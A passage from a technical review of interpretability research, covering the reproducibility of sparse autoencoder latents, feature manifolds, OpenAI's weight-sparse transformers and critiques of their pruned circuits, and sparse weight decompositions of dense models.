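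Only 42% of the latents were shared between training runs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, whereas wider dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more between runs than TopK SAEs did. The unshared latents had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which scored 0.865. One training run can therefore miss meaningful latents that another finds.

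Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to these results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted how often each latent of a chosen run had a close match in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, though most reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. This figure is hard to compare with the 42% because the dictionaries were half as wide, the model was different, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

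Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The descriptions of the two groups also differed. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with an accuracy of 0.88.

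Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the directions of the unstable latents differed between runs but together covered much the same region of the activation space. Although this region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable latents, the overlap makes it unlikely that the unstable latents are just noise. An analyst still can't treat any one of them as a unit, because another run would divide the same region differently.

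Good reconstruction or good behaviour therefore doesn't imply that latents are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about SAEs trained on different amounts of data. This matters for replay, the reuse of stored activations, because Koriagin and colleagues judged how much data an SAE needs mainly by explained variance and didn't test whether the same latents would reappear in another run.

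### Making dictionaries more stable

One way to get a reproducible dictionary is to train several and keep what they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and was competitive on other tests. The method requires several full training runs for each layer.

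Two other methods change the SAE itself. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish between a stable dictionary and stable codes, where a code is the list of latent values for one activation. They prove that even if two runs learn exactly the same directions, their encoders may choose different latents for the same activation and reconstruct it equally well. To rule this out, the dictionary *D* should roughly preserve the length of every code **z** that can occur:

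$$(1-\delta)\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert^2 \le \lVert D\mathbf{z} \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert^2$$

where δ is a small number. The toy dictionary from the first section violates this condition. Its directions for "French text" and "computer code" are exact opposites, so a code with both at strength 1 has a squared length of 2, but its reconstruction is zero.

Checking the condition for every possible combination of latents would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues apply it only to combinations that occur in the data. They also let latents take negative values, so that one latent can replace a pair of opposites, and address the weakness of the usual single-step encoder. They report that two versions of the resulting SAE are more stable than standard TopK SAEs and reconstruct activations better. They define stability only as agreement between runs, because nobody can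 check whether the runs match the model's true features.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a simpler change. The paper gives each latent an alignment score, which is the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. A score of 1 means that if the activation is exactly what the latent writes at strength 2, the encoder also reads a strength of 2, apart from the bias. In ordinary SAEs, many latents score close to 1, but a substantial group scores near 0. Higher-scoring latents were more likely to reappear in another run (correlation 0.65) and slightly easier to describe (0.32).

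Aligned training forces every score to be exactly 1. Training adjusts a free vector **a** for each latent, and the program calculates the encoder direction from it and the decoder direction **d**:

$$\mathbf{w}_{enc} = \mathbf{a} + \frac{1 - \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

In SAEs with 4,096 latents and a sparsity penalty, this training method reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero, without the auxiliary loss that OpenAI used for GPT-4. It also improved reconstruction. Two TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents trained this way on Gemma 2 2B resembled each other more throughout training than two trained the ordinary way. The evidence comes from only two fairly small models. On Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was slightly better at separating a concept from a misleading correlate when few latents were active.

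Runs can also agree because they share a starting point. Brzozowski and Chung argue that this explains the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, an earlier design whose runs all began from the same clusters of data. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first *Gemma Scope* library started from the same seed, so its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may be more similar than independent training would make them. A frozen decoder is the extreme case, since two runs with the same random directions agree perfectly before any training.

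### Whether any width gives the basic units

Researchers could in principle solve the seed problem by averaging over many runs, but they would still have to choose a width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether some width yields a canonical set of units. Such a set would be unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

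To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and moved latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones, which they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it represents something the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates what the dictionary already represents, and it can replace the similar latents instead. In GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the narrow dictionary tended to lower the error, so they used this threshold to separate novel latents from variants of existing ones.

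This gives a rough measure of how much of a wider dictionary comes from splitting. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 were novel, including one for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 resembled latents among the 768 in the narrowest dictionary. At these small widths, most of the additional latents therefore covered something new, so the narrowest dictionary was clearly incomplete. Some latents in the wider dictionaries resembled several narrow ones at once, which ordinary splitting does not explain.

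Leask and colleagues attribute these cases to composition. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active for each object. The nine latents are sparser but add no information, and they obscure that the model represents colour and shape separately.

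To test whether real latents are also combinations, the team trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of similar width.

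This is good evidence that latents in wide dictionaries share a lot of structure, but weaker evidence that they are not units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein, and a model could well have a separate feature for him that lies close to those for scientists and Germany. Both language models in the study were small, and none of the SAEs was as wide as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

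Chanin and colleagues measure absorption by finding words that a probe recognises but the matching latents miss, then checking whether another latent supplies the missing direction. This works only for properties that a program can label, such as spelling, so the rates, which rise with width and sparsity, don't show how many latents in a whole dictionary are affected.

The first section used one example to show how the sparsity penalty causes absorption. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives more general conditions that any dictionary must satisfy once training has minimised its loss. One condition is that no latent can fire only when another is active. A latent for "short" would violate this, because it would fire only when the latent for "starts with S" is active. Training must therefore either switch off the general latent for that word or replace it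 with narrower ones, even if the model itself represents both features. So splitting and absorption are not evidence that a model lacks general features.

Dorrell also shows that an extremely wide dictionary would keep splitting until every direction in the data had its own latent, so there is no natural width at which splitting stops. His analysis assumes an ideal encoder and the older penalty on latent strength, so designs with a different loss, such as Matryoshka SAEs, can behave differently. In his tests on real SAEs, the conditions held on the training data but failed increasingly as text became less similar to it. The latents therefore depend partly on the text researchers choose, which we would not expect if they were units of the model alone.

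### Features on curves and surfaces

All the tests so far treat a feature as a single direction, but some concepts vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differ only in a day, an age, a temperature or a colour. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. Researchers call such shapes manifolds. When the team gradually moved an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the positions in between are also meaningful.

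A circle of radius 1 in a plane shows how an SAE might represent such a shape. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active at once. If only one latent may be active, the SAE has to cover the circle with patches. For *n* evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is

$$E(n) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

| Latents on the circle | Average squared error |
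|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 |

On a curve, each doubling of the number of latents removes roughly three quarters of the remaining error but never all of it. On a surface, halving the size of the patches takes four times as many latents instead of twice as many.

These latents compete with those for rare concepts. Going from 16 to 32 latents on the circle lowers the error by about 0.0095, or 0.0006 per additional latent, whenever the circular feature is present. A latent for a separate concept of strength 1 would remove an error of 1 whenever that concept occurs. Refining the circle therefore reduces the average error more if the circular feature is at least 1,700 times as common as the concept. If the circular feature occurs on one token in 1,000, refining it would take priority over any concept that occurs less than once in 1.7 million tokens. A dictionary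 could then grow for a long time while adding few new concepts. The example assumes that both features are equally strong and that only one latent per feature can fire, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* examines how curved features interact with dictionary width.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish between capture, in which a small fixed group of latents covers a whole shape, and tiling, in which each latent covers one patch of it. They tested both on artificial mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions, using SAEs with 512 latents. Capture worked best with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated latents. With more, many redundant latents fired for each point and became less specific, which the team calls dilution. SAEs on real language models also showed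 a mixture of capture and tiling, so individual latents rarely revealed the shape.

The group suggests that curved features also explain why dictionaries differ between seeds, since many sets of patches cover a shape equally well. The tests described above would hardly detect this on a simple circle. If two runs each place four evenly spaced latents on the circle, every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other run, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707 and they count as a match. Two runs can differ much more on shapes that extend into many dimensions, and the unstable latents in GPT-2 covered a region with many dimensions.

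If the model uses a curve as a whole, a latent that covers one patch of it can be useful and may be reproducible without being one of the model's own units. Setting that latent to a high value can move the activation off the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason why steering with single latents often fails. They therefore search for groups of latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. In the artificial data, this method recovered the known shapes without labels. They consider it unreliable on real SAEs, because many latents respond to more than one thing, but they know of no better option. Applying it to a large library would mean deciding which latents belong together before describing them.

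## Weight-sparse transformers: training a model to have few connections

Researchers use SAEs and transcoders to find readable parts in a trained model, but it is still unclear whether those parts are the model's own. They can avoid this problem by training a model whose neurons and weights are readable to begin with. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

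In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every MLP neuron is connected to every number in the residual stream. Training can therefore spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Giving each neuron only a few connections limits this sharing, so the team hoped that each concept would end up in a few neurons of its own. The design differs from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token but have almost no zero weights.

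### Holding weights at zero

The models are similar to OpenAI's GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which the paper calls channels. The training text is Python code generated by two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

After each training step, the program ranks the entries of every weight matrix by absolute size, keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has six weights and the program keeps two. If a step leaves the matrix at (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7, 0.2, 0.02), the program changes it to (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7, 0, 0). The next step updates all six entries, including the zeros, so training can still change which connections exist. If the update moves one of the zeros to 0.8, for example, that weight replaces the −0.7.

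Training starts with a dense model and usually lowers the share of nonzero weights over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The training program is also meant to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop activating.

Activations are sparse too, though much less so than the weights. A rule called AbsTopK keeps only the quarter of values with the largest absolute size wherever a block reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back. Unlike the TopK rule in SAEs, it also keeps large negative values. Some activation sparsity made the circuits smaller for a given level of capability, but too much made them larger.

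One part of the model is dense, a table with a score for every pair of tokens, which the model uses to adjust its prediction based on the most recent token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens tend to follow which.

### Pruning the model down to one task

The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the correct continuation depends on whether earlier code made a variable a set or a string.

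To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues delete as many nodes as they can while the model still performs the task. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or the point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one residual channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

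Deleting a node means fixing its value at its average over the training text, which researchers call mean ablation. Each node *i* has a learned number τᵢ that determines whether it stays:

$$x_i \to m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *x̄*ᵢ is the node's average. The program adjusts the numbers τᵢ to minimise the task loss plus a constant times the number of remaining nodes. The on-off switch needs the same kind of smooth approximation as the thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

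This search takes a lot of compute because the results depend heavily on its settings. The team tuned these settings separately for each combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time, or 5,120 runs per model across all 20 tasks.

### The string-closing circuit

The simplest circuit the team describes closes strings. In the model's vocabulary, an opening bracket and quotation mark are one token, either `("` or `('`, and the task is to predict `")` or `')`.

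The circuit relies on an attention head, which works with three kinds of numbers. It multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each earlier token, and turns the products into weights that add up to 1. It then uses those weights to average the tokens' values. The circuit has four steps:

1. The opening token writes to residual channels that distinguish double from single quotation marks.
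2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark and acts as a "quote detector". The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it acts as a "quote type classifier".
3. At the last token of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key. It therefore attends to the opening mark and largely ignores the text in between.
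4. The head uses the classifier as its value and copies it to the last token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

As an invented example, suppose the query is 5, the key is 1 at the opening mark, and the key is 0 at ten other tokens. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 0.94. The head writes 0.94 if the classifier is +1, for a double mark, and −0.94 if it is −1, for a single mark.

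The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges in the whole model, so most of their connections play no part in the task. When the team also checked the nodes outside the task, some responded to a single concept across the whole training text, but others did not.

### Counting brackets and tracking variables

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or, for a nested list, with `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket detector" over all the tokens so far. Another head thresholds this average, so the model predicts `]]` only if the average is high enough.

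Knowing this mechanism, the team could predict when the model would fail. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 20 tokens average 0.1, the same as one in 10, so a long nested list should look like a short flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar capability. The team could also make the sparse model close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

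These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size, because they are about how the original model behaves on inputs not used in pruning. However, the description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the team considered less important. The circuit's six main channels also have 283 edges in the full model, which would make it hard to find without a task to start from.

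The third circuit tracks the type of a variable called `current`. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place again and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues describe this explanation as partial. They chose all three circuits because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### Circuit size and capability

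For the main comparison, the team pruned a sparse model and a dense model that were about equally good at predicting Python code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

Part of this gap may arise because the team measures circuit size mainly by counting edges. In a dense model, nearly every possible connection between two nodes is nonzero, so a circuit has many more edges than a sparse model's circuit with the same number of nodes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a later replication counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks.

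The team also ran the opposite test, deleting only the circuits. Performance on the tasks collapsed, even though the circuits make up a tiny fraction of the model's nodes. The circuits are therefore both necessary and sufficient for the tasks, at least under mean ablation.

Capability and circuit size depend on both the total number of weights and the number that are nonzero:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
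|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | worse | smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | better | smaller |
| More training text | better | usually larger |

The middle row is the most encouraging because it shows that a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights can be both more capable and easier to interpret. The wider model has more ways to arrange those weights and fewer of them per neuron. However, the team could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

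Circuit size also doesn't capture everything that makes a model easy to understand. A node is easier to explain if its effect depends only on whether it is on or off. When Gao and colleagues replaced each node's value with one of two fixed levels, models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance. The sparsity that makes circuits smaller can therefore make their individual nodes harder to explain. In the bracket circuit, for example, one node has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

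### Why sparse weights are slow

According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar capability, both to train and to run. Zeros scattered at random among the weights do little to speed up the chips that run language models, even though skipping multiplications by zero should in principle save work.

GPUs do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers at once. Even if only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, almost every block contains a few nonzero weights, so the GPU still has to load and multiply almost every block. Its general-purpose cores can skip the zeros, but on Nvidia's H100 they can perform only about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores. Skipping zeros also takes extra steps to find the remaining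 weights, and the team found it worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

Nvidia's chips support one regular form of sparsity, in which at least two weights in every group of four are zero, but this at most doubles the speed. Hardware built for scattered weights would not close the gap either, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

Training is also hard to make efficient. To decide which weights to keep, the program needs an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero, and it stores a running record of each weight's past updates. Even with a perfect method for skipping zeros, this part of the work would grow with the total number of weights. The team believes these problems can be solved, but that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

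### Bridges to an existing dense model

Sparse models might help explain dense ones even if they need too much compute to compete with them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. In the paper's first attempt, a sparse model is trained to follow the computation of an already trained dense model, with a bridge between the two before every attention block and every MLP.

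Each bridge consists of two linear maps, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, followed by the AbsTopK rule, converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the decoder converts them back. A bridge resembles an SAE, except that its latents are the residual channels of a working model. Sparse weights therefore connect the latents at one layer to those at the next, whereas separately trained SAEs have no such connections.

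The team also runs hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, because accurate translation alone would not make the two models compute in the same way. Training rewards hybrids whose predictions match the dense model's. With eight blocks there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose a model for each block, so the team trains only on hybrids that switch once.

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one node in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense one. For a string that starts with a double quotation mark, they calculated how much the "quote type" node would change if the mark were single. They then added the corresponding change to the dense model's activation:

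$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_{\text{dense}} = s\,(a_{\text{single}} - a_{\text{double}})\,\mathbf{g}$$

where *a* is the node's value in each case, **g** is the direction that the bridge assigns to the node, and *s* is a strength between 0 and 1. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, the team gave the model code ending in `return True` and changed a node to the value it would have after `while True`. This made the model more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker.

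The evidence comes from two tasks in one four-layer dense model, with nodes the team picked by hand. It shows that a direction found through a sparse model can steer a dense one, as SAE latents can, but not that the dense model closes strings with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception or refusals, because covering everything a frontier model does would take too much compute.

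### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

The paper's evidence for small circuits depends on the pruning method. A method that searches for any small set of nodes with a low task loss might find nodes that the full model does not use in the same way. In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested this by training new weight-sparse models on short, simple stories. The models had to predict the pronoun that matches a name, pick the right person's pronoun in a sentence with two names, and choose between a question mark and a full stop.

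The main results mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on the punctuation task. The circuits also looked interpretable. Four further tests then raised doubts about whether they were faithful:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher pruned a model for a rule it had never learned, which was to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
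- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to all tokens, and the circuit works only because its remaining value nodes hardly respond to anything but names.
- **Changed roles.** One node was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.
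- **Different generalisation.** The researcher pruned a model 100 times on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. The circuit can solve these by matching the right name or by choosing the opposite of the other person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the 77 circuits that met the target loss gave it a probability close to 0, so they must have used the wrong rule.

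A commenter on the post suggested how pruning can produce such circuits. In a large network, many nodes have effects that cancel out. If one node adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3, the score doesn't change. Deleting only the second raises the score by 3, although the original model never used this effect. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the search can find deletions that produce almost any result. The commenter had seen the same problem in circuits built from decomposed weights. They recommended deleting random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, since a faithful circuit should keep working whichever of them are missing.

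Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, can also help a pruned model. Deleting most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation layer magnifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can strongly affect the prediction. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its original values, circuits became much larger. Fixing the scaling improved generalisation in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so it does not solve the problem.

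The post also cites earlier work in which pruning made image networks with random weights perform well. Another commenter replied that finding a usable screw in a large enough pile of random metal pieces doesn't prove that looking at a screw reveals nothing about its purpose, and compared the results to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis. In that hypothesis, the selected parts of the network are trained further, whereas the cited results involved no training. The commenter accepted this correction.

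The criticism applies to some of OpenAI's results more than others. The replication used different text and usually set deleted nodes to zero, which gives smaller circuits than mean ablation. The researcher later suspected that mean ablation might have been more faithful, even though it requires larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. The bracket circuit has independent support because it correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model makes. But the circuits for most of the 20 tasks behind the 16-fold figure were tested only automatically. Deleting a circuit can show that its nodes matter, but not that they play the same role before and after pruning.

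Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard under which irrelevant nodes should be replaceable with any values they take on other text, not just their average. The researcher who ran the replication attributes the flaw to the pruning algorithm, not necessarily to weight-sparse training. The decisive test would be to repeat the comparison with a pruning method that finds faithful circuits and see whether the sparse models' circuits are still smaller.

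### Describing individual weights

Another way to avoid the problems of pruning is to examine one weight at a time in the complete model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) chose no task in advance and had a language model describe when individual weights matter across the full range of training text.

Their program sets each weight to zero in turn and measures how much the predictions change at every token. It collects the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens of context on either side. It then requests 100 short Python functions from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each meant to pick out the collected tokens, and keeps the best one. For one weight in OpenAI's model, for example, the function checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

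To score a function *f*, the program removes the weight everywhere except where *f* applies, and then removes it only where *f* applies. If *CE*₀ is the original model's loss and Δ*CE* is the increase from removing the weight everywhere, the two scores are

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{\Delta CE}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\neg f} - CE_0}{\Delta CE}$$

where *CE*_f is the loss with the weight present only where *f* applies, and *CE*_¬f is the loss with it present only elsewhere. Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight present only where *f* applies, recovery is 0.9. If it is 2.009 with the weight present only elsewhere, the inverse is 0.1. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse, so the final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, here 0.9. A weight counts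 as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75 and the function applies to no more than half of all tokens.

This check is stricter than the usual one for SAE latents because the description must account for where the weight affects the model's predictions, not just where something is active.

The study tested nonzero MLP weights from four models: OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense story model from the February replication, and Pythia 70M, an ordinary dense model. The strictest test used ten new text samples and counted only weights whose average score was reliably high.

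| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model (sparse) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model (sparse) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model (dense) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a version of the study for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the column for new text. The strictest test is more informative because many of the dense models' successes disappeared under it. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

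The story models are the fairest comparison, since both have the same architecture and training text. In these models, sparse training raised the share of interpretable weights about sixfold on the strictest test. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the predictions were interpretable in the sparse models. Replacing Gemini with other language models changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

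Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also claim that the great majority of all parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this is true mainly because they count weights that are zero. About 99% of the weights in OpenAI's model are zero and do nothing. Of the nonzero weights, 85% failed the strictest test.

Some of these weights may have a clear role that the method cannot express. A function of nearby tokens cannot easily test whether a phrase refers to a person. In OpenAI's string-closing circuit, one weight matters only inside an open string. The best function based on a single token scored −0.98, but one that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

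A neuron's weights can reveal details that its activations don't. One neuron in OpenAI's model fires on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these respond to single digits, others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its input weights activate it on those verbs, and others suppress it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed".

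Describing a model at this level of detail takes much more work. At 100 candidate functions per weight, a model with 50,000 nonzero weights needs 5 million functions, and one with 50 million would need 5 billion. Scoring each function takes two more runs of the sparse model over the test text. Weight-sparse training removes the need for a separate dictionary but increases the number of parts to describe.

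*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public viewer for OpenAI's Python model, with automatic labels for every MLP neuron and residual channel. Standard methods produced labels such as "snippets of code", which would fit any neuron or channel in a model that handles only Python, so the team wrote a special prompt for code. Positive and negative values get separate labels because both carry meaning in this model. For example, one neuron is strongly positive on `for` and strongly negative on `sorted`. The team warns that this work has not been fully validated.

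### Larger models and other kinds of sparsity

As of October 2026, the largest published weight-sparse language models still appear to be OpenAI's, with tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also describes scaling past this size while keeping the models interpretable as an unsolved problem. OpenAI's team would like to build fully interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

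Other groups have tried forms of sparsity that take less compute or are easier to add. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense and restricted the activations. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, but only eight can be active on each token. On the usual test of automatic descriptions, its neurons scored 87%, compared with 61% for those of a dense model that predicts text equally well. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer MLP neurons were enough to nearly reproduce the model's prediction. These circuits came from setting all other MLP neurons to zero, so they need the same faithfulness checks as the pruned circuits of weight-sparse models.

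Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test dictionaries against known units. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its MLPs and compared the latents with the directions its neurons write. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and the closest latent was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. This supports the idea that imitating a computation reveals more about its parts than reconstructing its output does. Neither method recovered the neurons exactly.

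Adding sparsity after training would avoid having to train a new model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes attention sparse in this way, so that each token draws on fewer others while the model keeps its original loss. The method leaves the weights dense, and the paper does not establish whether sparsity from the start would give simpler circuits. Deleting weights from a trained model may not be enough either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that doing so in an image model made the weights more modular but not the computation. Methods such as *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead look for sparse parts within the weights of existing models.

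## Weight decompositions and plain neurons: other units in existing models

Weight-sparse training only helps with models built for the purpose, and the models people use are dense. Three lines of work look for readable units in the weights or neurons of these dense models. An SAE latent describes part of the model's state at one point, while a unit made from weights also shows what the model reads to compute something and where it writes the result.

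### Splitting a matrix into sparse paths

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, an August 2026 paper by Yan, Huang and colleagues, replaces a dense weight matrix *W* with the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, that contain many zeros. The method, SWD for short, looks for the pair that best reproduces the matrix's outputs on a small sample of activations **h**:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}W - \mathbf{h}AB \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert A \rVert_0 + \lVert B \rVert_0 \le K$$

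where ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries and *K* is the number allowed. Each column of *A*, together with the matching row of *B*, forms one unit. The column lists what the unit reads and the row lists what it writes. Suppose a unit reads input 1 with weight 1 and input 4 with weight −1, and writes to output 2 with weight 0.5. If the two inputs are 3 and 1, the unit's value is 2, and it adds 1 to output 2.

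Finding the best possible pair would take far too long, so the program holds one matrix fixed, fits the other by least squares, and keeps only the largest entries. It then swaps the matrices' roles, up to 40 times.

"Sparse" is a relative term here. The main GPT-2 test uses an MLP matrix with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, which SWD splits into 768 units. In the main setting, *K* is half the number of weights in the original matrix, so each unit has an average of 1,536 connections out of a possible 3,840.

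SWD needs very little data because it starts from the trained weights, whereas a transcoder has to learn the computation from examples. On that GPT-2 matrix, SWD used 16,384 tokens and raised the model's loss by 0.0009. Transcoders reached a similar loss with 2 million tokens. On one matrix of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, SWD used 2,048 tokens and the transcoders used 67 to 134 million. Yan and colleagues point out that these figures compare data, not computation. A version of SWD that uses no activations reproduces the weights more closely but damages the model's predictions more when *K* is small.

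### Circuit sizes under SWD

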